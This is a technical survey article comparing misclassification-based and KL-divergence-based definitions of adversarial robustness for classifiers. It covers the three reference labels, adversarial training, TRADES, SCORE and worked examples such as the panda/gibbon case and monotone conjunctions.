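# Information-Theoretic and Misclassification-Based Definitions of Adversarial Robustness

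## Background: true labels, predicted probabilities and perturbations

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to stay correct when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known example. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the photograph's pixel values were shifted by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, the picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

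"Gibbon" is wrong by three standards. It differs from the network's prediction for the original photograph, from the true label of the original, and from the true label of the altered photograph. These three reference labels are the same for the panda, but they differ when the network's first prediction was already wrong or when the small change to the photograph changes its true label. Published definitions of robustness differ in which reference label they use and in how they score the prediction. Some only count whether it is an error, while others measure how far the network's probabilities are from the correct ones. The dispute over whether robustness reduces accuracy depends heavily on which definition each side has in mind.

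### The true labelling and the best possible classifier

A classification problem starts from a data distribution p_d(x, y), the joint probability of an input x and a label y. This distribution determines the true labelling p_d(y|x), which is the probability of each label given x. For example, the true labelling of a blurred photograph might give "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.2. The hard label is the most probable class, here "cat". Some theoretical work instead assigns every input a single correct label c(x), as in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018).

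The learned classifier, or hypothesis, is written h(x) when it outputs a class and p_θ(y|x) when it outputs probabilities, where θ is its adjustable parameters. The simplest score is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. Its average over the data distribution is the error rate, also called the risk.

The Bayes classifier outputs the most probable true class at every input. It predicts "cat" for the blurred photograph and is wrong 20% of the time, which is the lowest possible error rate for that input. Averaging 1 − max_y p_d(y|x) over all inputs gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. This limit applies only when predictions are checked against labels drawn from the distribution, since the Bayes classifier is always correct when checked against the hard label. Robustness papers use both conventions, so "zero error" can mean different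 things in different papers.

### The perturbation ball

The attacker may replace x with any x' in a set B(x), the perturbation ball, which usually contains all points within a fixed distance ε of x. For images, the distance is most often the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and airplane. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual radius is ε = 8/255, so the attacker may raise or lower each stored value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe this as the most common CIFAR setting, and the experiments in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still use it.

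Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs, to explain why such a small budget can do harm. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. At ε = 8/255, the score can rise by about 96m, while no single number changes by more than about 0.03. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbations computed as if the networks were linear reliably cause misclassifications.

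Choosing a radius also involves a judgement about the data, namely that the true label is the same throughout the ball. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use thresholds from earlier literature that were chosen so that the true label "should stay the same". The assumption is false for a large enough ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniform gray, and then no classifier could recover the label. Diochnos and colleagues call the assumption "truth proximity" and accept it as reasonable for images that look alike to people, but they deny that it holds in general.

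### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Let P be the true label probabilities at some input and Q the predicted ones. Three quantities from information theory relate them:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

CE(P, Q) = −Σ P(y) ln Q(y)

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y)/Q(y)] = CE(P, Q) − H(P)

The entropy H(P) is the uncertainty in the labels that remains even if we know P exactly. The cross-entropy CE(P, Q) is the average penalty for predicting with Q when labels come from P. Subtracting H(P) from CE(P, Q) gives the KL divergence, the part of the penalty due to Q differing from P.

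For the blurred photograph, P = (0.8, 0.2), and one model predicts Q = (0.6, 0.4). The entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.500, and the cross-entropy is −0.8 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.592. The KL divergence is the difference, about 0.092. A second model that predicts (0.99, 0.01) has the same 0-1 loss because it also picks "cat", but its KL divergence is about 0.429 because it gives a probability of only 0.01 to a label that occurs one time in five. If it gave "dog" a probability of zero, the divergence would be infinite. KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For the first model, KL(Q||P) is about 0.105.

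The panda example is simpler. If its true label is certain, the entropy is zero and the KL divergence is −ln of the probability the network assigns to "panda". This is 0.55 for the original photograph. For the altered one, at most 0.7% probability remains for "panda", so the divergence is at least 4.96. The 0-1 loss goes from 0 to 1.

### Training when there is no attacker

A training set does not contain the true labelling. It typically contains one label for each input, drawn from that labelling, and the usual training loss is −ln p_θ(y|x) for the label y that happened to come up. Averaged over possible draws of y, this loss is the cross-entropy between p_d(y|x) and p_θ(y|x), which splits as above:

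average loss = average of H(p_d(y|x)) + average of KL(p_d(y|x) || p_θ(y|x))

The first term depends only on the data, so changing θ does not affect it. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. (Because −ln is convex, Jensen's inequality shows that Σ P(y)·(−ln[Q(y)/P(y)]) is at least −ln Σ Q(y), which is zero.) The loss is therefore smallest when p_θ(y|x) = p_d(y|x). Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) start their analysis from this property in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. For the blurred photograph, if the model gives "cat" probability q, the average loss is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.8, where its derivative is zero.

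This ideal result requires unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the true labelling. When it holds, picking the model's most probable class gives the Bayes classifier, so the model with the lowest divergence also has the lowest error rate. That makes cross-entropy a sensible surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the error count. Gradient-based training can't use the error count itself because a tiny change to θ usually changes no predicted class, which leaves the count unchanged.

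### Adversarial training

With an attacker in the picture, Mądry and colleagues replace the ordinary average loss by a worst-case one:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over x' in B(x) of L(θ, x', y) ]

Here L is the training loss, normally cross-entropy. The maximisation inside the brackets attacks the current model, and the minimisation outside trains it. In practice the two steps alternate.

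Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner search. It starts at a random point in the ball, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into the ball if it has left. On CIFAR-10 they took 7 steps of size 2/255 within a ball of radius 8/255. The outer update then treats the resulting point as an ordinary training example and adjusts θ to lower the loss there. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient used in this update is a valid descent direction for the worst-case objective if the function is smooth and the search finds a true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues argue from experiment that the procedure still works. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate local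 maxima with nearly equal loss and no outliers, which suggests but does not prove that one run usually gets close to the worst case.

A one-step inner search is not enough at this radius, since networks trained on one-step attacks showed no robustness to PGD. The PGD-trained network classified 87.3% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on unperturbed images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still uses nearly the same recipe, with the same radius and step size and 10 steps instead of 7, though it adds as many as 50 million synthetic images.

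The objective replaces the input x with x' but keeps the label y. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial training as learning from a labeller that "copies labels from nearby points". This copying is harmless if the true labelling is constant across the ball, but if the labelling varies, the objective penalises a model for giving the correct probabilities at x', and the previous subsection's argument that the true labelling minimises the loss no longer holds. This problem is the starting point for the worst-case KL risks that Pang and colleagues compare.

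### How researchers score robustness on images

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed test images. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly at every point of the ball. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run attacks and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a failed attack does not show that no successful one exists.

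In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed how loose the bound can be by retesting more than 50 published models and lowering the measured robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. Their tool, AutoAttack, runs a fixed sequence of four attacks and needs no tuning: two improved versions of PGD, one attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and one that uses no gradients. Earlier tests were unreliable partly because of the surrogate loss. Multiplying a network's raw scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the predicted probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. A fragile model then looks robust because PGD has no gradient to follow.

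RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their robust accuracy, with AutoAttack as the standard test. Its top CIFAR-10 entry at ε = 8/255 has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. An ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robust accuracy. The second entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but 73.10% after an attack adapted to it was tried.

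The leaderboard also supplies raw evidence that robustness comes with lower accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at this radius with ordinary ones. Their clean accuracy was on average 12.0 percentage points lower than that of the best ordinary model. Much of that gap reflects the ordinary model's better architecture, and the gap was 7.6 points when the comparison was with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. These figures show a loss of accuracy in the models people have trained, but they don't show whether it comes from the training methods, a shortage of data, or the definition of robustness that the training objective encodes.

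All of these scores count errors against the test label of the original image. Training may use a divergence as the loss even though evaluation uses the 0-1 loss.

### Two senses of "information theoretic"

The same literature also uses "information theoretic" in an unrelated sense. Diochnos and colleagues apply the term to all of their definitions, although these are the misclassification risks, which count wrong answers and contain no divergence. They mean that the definitions depend only on whether a harmful x' exists in the ball, not on how much computation an attacker would need to find it. For example, *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) gives a two-label problem and a classifier whose risk is almost zero against attackers with limited computing power, but whose "information theoretic risk" is about 1/2, the same as random guessing.

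Other papers apply the term "information-theoretic" to the learner. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) presents tasks where robust learning is information-theoretically easy, meaning that a modest amount of data suffices, but computationally intractable in a standard restricted model of computation. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study a simple model in which robust learning needs extra data. They call this need "information theoretic" because it remains whatever the training algorithm.

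Here "information-theoretic" describes the score, meaning that a definition measures the gap between true and predicted probabilities with a divergence such as KL. This sense is independent of the first. A KL risk that takes the maximum over the whole ball is information-theoretic in both senses. The error counts of Diochnos and colleagues are information-theoretic only in the first sense, and the cross-entropy that a seven-step PGD search finds is information-theoretic only in the second.

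## Definitions that count misclassified perturbed inputs

Researchers first measured adversarial robustness as a distance. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x that a network f classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

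Here ‖r‖₂ is the straight-line length of the change, m is the number of pixel values, and the second condition keeps x + r a valid image. The exact minimum is hard to find for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) with a standard optimiser and adjusted the weight c until the network labelled x + r as l. They found a nearly invisible adversarial change for every image they tried, on every network. On the image classifier AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

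A classifier can have a large distance of this kind and still be inaccurate. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, varying only the penalty on large weights. The test errors were 7.4%, 9.4% and 20%, and the average distortions needed to reduce accuracy to zero were 0.062, 0.1 and 0.14 respectively, so the least accurate classifier required the most distortion.

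The method also assumes that the network classifies the original image correctly and that the change does not alter the image's content. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that "imperceptibly tiny perturbations of a given image do not normally change the underlying class". Later work often dropped one of these assumptions. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that there is still no universally agreed definition.

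### Three reference labels

Diochnos and colleagues sorted the existing definitions by reference label. They fix a radius for the ball B(x) and ask how often an attacker can succeed within it. With h(x) for the predicted class and c(x) for the single correct label, the three risks are:

prediction-change risk = Pr over x [ some x' in B(x) has h(x') ≠ h(x) ]

corrupted-instance risk = Pr over x [ some x' in B(x) has h(x') ≠ c(x) ]

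error-region risk = Pr over x [ some x' in B(x) has h(x') ≠ c(x') ]

At radius zero, prediction-change risk is always zero, while corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk equal the ordinary error rate. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls corrupted-instance risk "constant-in-the-ball", because a classifier passes at x only if it outputs c(x) throughout the ball. It calls error-region risk "exact-in-the-ball", because the classifier must match c exactly throughout the ball. The three-way division is still used, for example in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), which objects to the prediction-change version because it ignores the true labels.

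For each risk, Diochnos and colleagues also define a robustness, which is the average distance from x to the nearest x' that meets its condition. A good classifier has low risk and high robustness. Diochnos and colleagues place Szegedy and colleagues' distance in the prediction-change family.

The definitions differ on some perturbed inputs. Suppose a few extra pen strokes turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. A classifier that changes its answer from 3 to 8 is correct, but two of the three definitions count the new image as a successful attack. The table shows which definitions count a given x' as adversarial.

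| What happens between x and x' | Prediction-change | Corrupted-instance | Error-region |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label stays, prediction goes from right to wrong (the panda) | yes | yes | yes |
| True label changes, prediction changes with it | yes | yes | no |
| True label changes, prediction keeps the old label | no | no | yes |
| True label stays, prediction goes from wrong to right | yes | no | no |
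| True label stays, prediction stays wrong | no | yes | yes |

A perturbation can correct a classifier's mistake on an input x. Prediction-change risk counts this as an attack. Corrupted-instance and error-region risk don't count the perturbed image, but they still record a failure at x, because the ball around x includes x itself, which the classifier gets wrong. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the question of whether x should then be the "adversarial" point from its neighbour's perspective, but keeps the usual definition.

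### When the three agree

Diochnos and colleagues name the two assumptions that make the definitions coincide. Initial correctness means that h(x) = c(x) for every original input, which is enough to make prediction-change and corrupted-instance risk equal. Truth proximity is the constant-label assumption from the background section, c(x') = c(x), which is enough to make corrupted-instance and error-region risk equal. Under both assumptions, h(x) = c(x) = c(x'), so all three definitions compare h(x') with the same label.

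If an assumption rarely fails, the risks it links are still close. Prediction-change and corrupted-instance risk can disagree only at inputs that h gets wrong, so the gap between them is at most the error rate. Corrupted-instance and error-region risk can disagree only at inputs whose ball contains a change of true label, so their gap is at most the probability of drawing such an input. That probability depends only on the data and the radius, so a better classifier doesn't lower it.

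There is also a one-sided bound that learning theorists rely on:

corrupted-instance risk ≤ error rate + prediction-change risk

If h(x') differs from c(x), then either h was already wrong at x or h(x') differs from h(x). *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) treats the probabilities of these two cases separately. It defines "boundary volume" as the probability that an input falls within a given radius of the decision boundary, and gives an efficient algorithm that keeps both probabilities low when the data suit a flat boundary. For Gaussian data, *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) extends the approach to every two-label function whose boundary volume grows at most linearly with the radius.

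### A perfect classifier

A simple test of a definition is to apply it to a classifier that is never wrong (h = c). Its error-region risk is zero at every radius and its error-region robustness is infinite, because the attacker has no misclassified point to find. Its prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks both equal the probability that the ball around an input contains a point with a different true label, which can be as high as 1.

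Gourdeau and colleagues give parity functions as an extreme case. The inputs are strings of bits, and the label records whether the number of ones in certain chosen positions is odd or even. Flipping the bit in any of those positions changes the true label. An attacker who may flip one bit therefore succeeds at every input against the perfect classifier, under either of these two definitions.

Corrupted-instance risk can be lower for a wrong classifier than for the perfect one. Suppose an input is three random bits, and its label is true only when all three are 1. With a budget of one flip, an adversary can change the perfect classifier's output on 111 and on the three inputs with exactly one 0. The perfect classifier therefore fails at four of the eight inputs and has a risk of 1/2. A classifier that always outputs "false" fails only at 111 and has a risk of 1/8. In *Sample Complexity of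 Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) proves that, on uniformly random bits with a one-flip budget, "always false" has lower risk than the perfect classifier for every function that requires some set of bits all to be 1.

Corrupted-instance risk favors constant functions more as the ball grows. Suppose that there are two classes and the ball covers the whole input space. If a classifier uses both labels, an attacker can move any input to a point where the classifier outputs the wrong one, so its corrupted-instance risk is 1. A constant classifier fails only on the class it never predicts, so the lowest risk is achieved by always predicting the more common class. Under error-region risk, the best classifier is c itself, and every other classifier has a risk of 1, because an attacker can move every input to a single point where the classifier disagrees with c. Prediction-change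 risk is zero for any constant function, including one that always predicts the rarer class. Experiments don't use balls this large, but the three-bit example shows the same effect with a budget of one flip.

A learner may be unable to tell from ordinary data how to keep error-region risk low. Gourdeau and colleagues describe a distribution in which the first two bits are always equal and the true label copies one of them. No number of examples can show which bit it copies, and a learner that picks either one has an ordinary error rate of zero. But once an attacker flips one of the two bits, the two possible labeling rules disagree, so any classifier must contradict one of them. The classifier's error-region risk is therefore at least 1/2 under at least one of the rules. Gourdeau and colleagues extend the argument to show that no non-trivial class of functions on bit strings is efficiently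 learnable with low error-region risk from random examples alone, if the guarantee must hold for every distribution.

Even a classifier that makes very few errors can be vulnerable to small perturbations. Diochnos and colleagues prove that if the inputs are n uniformly random bits and a classifier has 1% error, flipping about 1.17√n bits per input is enough to raise its error-region risk to 50%. With 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips, little more than 1% of the input. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extend this to any "concentrated" input space, where most points lie close to any set of non-negligible probability. The misclassified inputs form such a set, so most inputs are close to one that the classifier gets wrong. They leave open whether natural images are concentrated in this way.

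### How far apart the definitions can be

The three-bit function above is a monotone conjunction, meaning it is true exactly when every bit in some list is 1. Diochnos and colleagues use these functions to compare the definitions where they can calculate everything. The true function c has a list of |c| bits, the hypothesis h has a list of |h| bits, and all inputs are equally likely. Distance is the number of bits an attacker flips.

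Prediction-change robustness is easy to derive. If h(x) is true, which has probability 2^(−|h|), one flip makes it false. If h(x) is false, the attacker has to turn every 0 on the hypothesis's list into a 1. A random input has |h|/2 zeros there on average, so:

prediction-change robustness = |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|)

For error-region robustness, the attacker needs any point where h and c disagree. One way to get there is to make the function with the shorter list true while the other stays false. That takes at most one flip for each bit on the shorter list, plus one more in case the other function has come out true as well. So whenever h differs from c:

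error-region robustness ≤ 1 + min(|h|, |c|)

Now let |h| = 50 and |c| = 5, and suppose that the hypothesis's list includes all five of the true ones. The hypothesis is false for practically every input, while the truth is true for one input in 32, so the error rate is about 3%. The prediction-change robustness is about 25 flips. The corrupted-instance robustness is about 24, because the attacker usually still has to make h true. But the error-region robustness can't exceed 6 and is about 2.5, since an attacker who sets the missing bits among the five makes the true label change while h stays false. The hypothesis is very robust by the first two definitions because its output hardly depends on its input.

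This happens with a standard learning algorithm too. FIND-S starts with every bit on its list and drops a bit whenever a positive example has a 0 there. Diochnos and colleagues ran it on 100-bit inputs with 7,232 training examples. When the true list has 20 or more bits, a random input is positive less than once in 900,000 draws, so the training set almost never contains a positive example and the hypothesis keeps all 100 bits. This hypothesis has an average error below 0.01%. Its prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness are both about 50 flips, while its error-region robustness is about half the length of the true list, or 10 flips for a 20-bit list. A different algorithm, which never learns a list longer than the true one, gave nearly equal values for all three measures when the true list had 20 to 99 bits. How much the measures disagree therefore depends on the kind of mistakes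 the learner makes.

Unlike the others, error-region robustness can also change abruptly. It is infinite if h and c share the same five bits. Adding one redundant bit to the hypothesis lowers it to 6 or less, while prediction-change robustness rises slightly, from about 2.5 to about 3.

### The case for corrupted-instance risk

Most experiments nevertheless use corrupted-instance risk. The robust accuracy on RobustBench is an estimate of one minus this risk, and adversarial training minimises a smooth version of it.

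The main argument for corrupted-instance risk is that people can measure it. A test set supplies a label for each original input, and corrupted-instance risk needs no others. Error-region risk needs the true label at every point an attacker might choose, so Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, describe it as "typically not measurable". They reject prediction-change as an overall score because a trivial network that always makes the same incorrect prediction would satisfy it. Gourdeau and colleagues, who prefer error-region risk, concede that even on bit strings, computing it requires someone who can supply the true label of any input on request. They add that corrupted-instance risk also makes sense when there is no single correct label, because one can draw a pair (x, y) from the data and check whether some x' in the ball has h(x') ≠ y.

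Besides convenience, another reason to use the original label is that in some tasks it is what the user wants. If a smudge makes a 3 on a cheque look like an 8, the bank needs to know what the customer wrote. The name "corrupted instance" reflects this goal of recovering an input's true label from a damaged copy. Theorists who study regression often use the original input's true value in the same way. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) scores a prediction at x' by its squared distance from the true value at x. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) motivates a similar risk with a scenario in which neither the attacker nor the defender can see the future outcome.

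Diochnos and colleagues reply by distinguishing the definition of risk from methods of estimating it. They hold that corrupted-instance risk may serve as an approximation when true labels at x' are unavailable, but that error-region risk is still the quantity of interest if the attacker's aim is a misclassified input. The earlier bound limits the approximation's error to at most the probability that the ball contains a change of true label, which is negligible for some datasets and radii and large for others. Some researchers respond by letting the radius vary from point to point.

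### A hybrid definition

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, tighten the definition so that it covers only the panda case. They judge a classifier f against a base classifier g, such as human vision, and restrict the attacker to changes that g ignores:

average over x of [ max over x' in B(x) with g(x') = g(x) of ( 1{f(x') ≠ g(x)} − 1{f(x) ≠ g(x)} ) ]

The symbol 1{…} is 1 if the condition inside is true and 0 otherwise. The difference equals 1 only if f is right at x and wrong at x'. If f is already wrong at x, the term is 0, because Suggala and colleagues consider that an ordinary error and don't want to count it twice. They illustrate the restriction on g with images in which altering 4.5% of the pixels changes what a person sees, so a classifier that changes its answer to match the person's is not making an error.

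A perfect classifier and a constant one both have a hybrid risk of zero, because the definition ignores inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, and no perturbation changes a constant classifier's answer. Suggala and colleagues therefore minimise the ordinary error rate plus λ times the hybrid risk, where λ sets the weight on robustness. Under this objective, the true function in the three-bit example scores 0 and "always false" scores 1/8, so the true function ranks better, as it should. They use this combined objective to argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict.

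The hybrid definition requires g's label at the perturbed point, so it is no easier to measure than error-region risk. It also doesn't count the error when a perturbation changes the true label but not the classifier's output, such as when the classifier still outputs 3 after the digit has become an 8. This error produced the error-region definition's low figure in the 50-bit example.

### Relevant perturbations, irrelevant perturbations and stability

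*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) provides terms for these cases. A relevant perturbation changes an input's true class, and an irrelevant one does not. Either kind can be small or large. Liu defines a genuine adversarial example as the result of a small, irrelevant perturbation that changes the prediction. A good model should be stable under irrelevant perturbations and respond to relevant ones. Prediction-change risk counts every change of prediction as a failure, whether or not the perturbation is relevant.

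Liu then relates three quantities for a single given perturbation of each input, for example a fixed kind of noise. Let A be the accuracy on unperturbed inputs and let S be the stability, the probability that the perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged. Robust accuracy here means the probability that the prediction after the perturbation matches the original true label. The relation is:

robust accuracy = A(2S − 1) + (1 − S)

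With two classes, a prediction is correct after the perturbation if it was correct before and did not change, or if it was wrong and flipped to the other class. If correctness and stability are independent, these cases have probabilities A·S and (1 − A)(1 − S), and their sum rearranges to Liu's formula. For A = 0.9 and S = 0.8, the sum is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

Without independence, the same A and S allow any robust accuracy from 0.70, if only correct predictions change, to 0.90, if all the wrong ones do. The argument also works only for two classes, although Liu states the relation for any number of equally common classes. With ten classes and A = S = 0, the formula gives a robust accuracy of 1, although the model could change from one wrong answer to another. More than two classes require a further assumption about where changed predictions go. If a wrong prediction that changes is equally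 likely to land on each of the K − 1 other classes, the second term becomes (1 − A)(1 − S)/(K − 1), and the example gives about 0.722 for ten classes.

Liu concludes from the two-class formula that when S is below 1/2, a more accurate model does worse under the perturbation, because robust accuracy changes by 2S − 1 for each unit of accuracy. The conclusion does not hold for an attacker who searches the whole ball. Such an attacker can leave a misclassified input unchanged, so the classifier never benefits from a flip from wrong to right. Worst-case robust accuracy is the probability that the prediction is right at x and the same throughout the ball. If S now stands for stability over the whole ball and the two events are still independent, that probability is A·S, or 0.72 in the example, and it rises with A for any fixed S above zero.

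## Definitions that measure the worst-case divergence from the true labelling

The risks in the previous section only count errors, using the 0-1 loss. Another family of definitions replaces that loss with KL divergence, which scores the model's predicted probabilities. Pang and colleagues use these definitions to argue that the standard objective for robust training penalises a model for giving the correct probabilities, and they propose a replacement that differs from it by one symbol.

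### Two worst-case KL risks

Without an attacker, the natural score is the average divergence between the true and predicted probabilities:

standard KL error = average over x of KL(p_d(y|x) || p_θ(y|x))

The average runs over inputs x from the data distribution. As before, p_d(y|x) is the true labelling and p_θ(y|x) is the prediction of a model with parameters θ. Now let an attacker replace x with the worst x' in the perturbation ball B(x). The formula has two places where x' could go, and this gives two risks:

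corrupted-instance KL risk = average over x of [ max over x' in B(x) of KL(p_d(y|x) || p_θ(y|x')) ]

SCORE = average over x of [ max over x' in B(x) of KL(p_d(y|x') || p_θ(y|x')) ]

Corrupted-instance KL risk compares the prediction at x' with the true probabilities at the original input. Pang and colleagues write it as R_Madry because they regard it as the KL version of the objective that Mądry and colleagues introduced. SCORE, the self-consistent robust error, evaluates both distributions at x'.

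Both risks are at least as large as the standard KL error, because the ball around x includes x. SCORE is zero when the model matches the true labelling throughout every ball. Corrupted-instance KL risk can be zero only if the true labelling is the same at any two data points that lie in each other's balls, since the model would otherwise have to output two different distributions at the same point.

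If the true labelling is constant within each ball, p_d(y|x) and p_d(y|x') are the same distribution, so the two risks are equal for every model. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows that under this condition, ordinary and robust training have the same best model in the limit of infinite data.

### The TRADES objective

A popular training method compares the model with itself. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting corrupted-instance risk into two parts. One is the ordinary error rate. The other, which they call the boundary error, is the probability that the model classifies an input correctly but has a decision boundary within ε of it. Their method, TRADES, has one training term for each part. In the KL form that Pang and colleagues use, the objective is:

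TRADES = average over x of [ KL(p_d(y|x) || p_θ(y|x)) + β · max over x' in B(x) of KL(p_θ(y|x) || p_θ(y|x')) ]

The number β sets the weight on robustness. Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ and state both terms for a general loss such as cross-entropy.

The second term contains no true label, so trainers can also compute it on unlabelled images. It is zero for any model that gives the same output everywhere, however inaccurate, so only the first term trains the model to match the true labels. The search for x' would never move if it started at x, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient vanishes, so Zhang and colleagues start from x plus a little random noise.

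With TRADES included, each of the three reference labels from the previous section has both an error count and a divergence:

| What the prediction at x' is compared with | 0-1 count | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own prediction at x | Prediction-change risk | Second term of TRADES |
| The true label of x | Corrupted-instance risk | Corrupted-instance KL risk |
| The true label of x' | Error-region risk | SCORE |

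The choice of reference label is separate from the choice of measure. Someone who objects to corrupted-instance KL risk may object to the reference label, to the use of a divergence, or only to the combination of the two.

### A two-point example

Suppose the data consist of two equally likely points, a and b, each of which lies in the other's perturbation ball. The true probability of class 1 is 0.9 at a and 0.6 at b. The first model outputs exactly these probabilities.

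For corrupted-instance KL risk, the attacker's best move is always to switch to the other point. When the original input is a, the divergence is KL(0.9||0.6), writing each distribution by its probability of class 1:

0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226

When the original is b, it is KL(0.6||0.9) ≈ 0.311. The average is 0.269 nats, the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural.

If a model outputs 0.75 at both points, the attacker gains nothing by moving an input. The divergences are KL(0.9||0.75) ≈ 0.072 and KL(0.6||0.75) ≈ 0.054, with an average of 0.063. No model can have a lower risk. If a model outputs q at a, the attacker can send both inputs there, so the risk is at least the average of KL(0.9||q) and KL(0.6||q). That average is smallest when q is the mean of 0.9 and 0.6, which is 0.75. The same argument applies at b.

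| Score, in nats | True labelling (0.9 and 0.6) | Constant 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KL error | 0 | 0.063 |
| Second term of TRADES, before multiplying by β | 0.269 | 0 |
| Corrupted-instance KL risk | 0.269 | 0.063 |
| SCORE | 0 | 0.072 |

SCORE ranks the two models in the opposite order to corrupted-instance KL risk. The constant model's SCORE is 0.072, slightly more than its standard KL error, because the attacker moves every input to *a*, where the model's prediction is further from the truth.

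The best model under TRADES lies between these two. For any β above zero, its predictions at a and b are closer together than the true probabilities, because moving them slightly together from the true labelling barely increases the first term but lowers the second at a steady rate. With β = 6, a setting that both Zhang and colleagues and Pang and colleagues use, the best model outputs about 0.757 at a and 0.745 at b, which removes almost all of the true difference.

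All of these models predict class 1 at both points, matching the hard labels. Every entry in the 0-1 column of the earlier table is therefore zero for these models, and the distorted probabilities do not reduce accuracy here.

### The self-consistency argument

Pang and colleagues conclude from this kind of behaviour that corrupted-instance KL risk is a faulty definition. Their argument has two premises:

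1. A model that outputs the true label probabilities at every input is perfect, so a sound definition of robust error should give it zero.
2. Corrupted-instance KL risk gives it more than zero whenever the label probabilities vary within a ball.

Corrupted-instance KL risk is therefore not a sound definition. Pang and colleagues call it a paradox that p_d(y|x) is not an optimally robust model with respect to itself, and say this contradicts the basic preconditions of supervised learning.

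The second premise is arithmetic, and the example confirms it. The first is stronger than the argument needs, because a score could have a minimum above zero, as cross-entropy does when labels are uncertain, and still rank the true labelling first. But corrupted-instance KL risk does not rank the true labelling first, since the constant 0.75 has a risk of 0.063 and the true labelling has a risk of 0.269.

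A defender of corrupted-instance risk can reject the first premise in both versions, because whether a model is perfect depends on its task. For Diochnos and colleagues, the task under this definition is to recover the original's label from a corrupted copy. The true labelling at x' instead gives the label of the corrupted copy itself. Suppose an attacker turns every input into b. Someone who sees b learns nothing about which point it came from, and the original's label is class 1 with probability (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75, which is what the constant model outputs. The "perfect" model outputs 0.6, which is right for a genuine b but wrong for the inputs the attacker produced.

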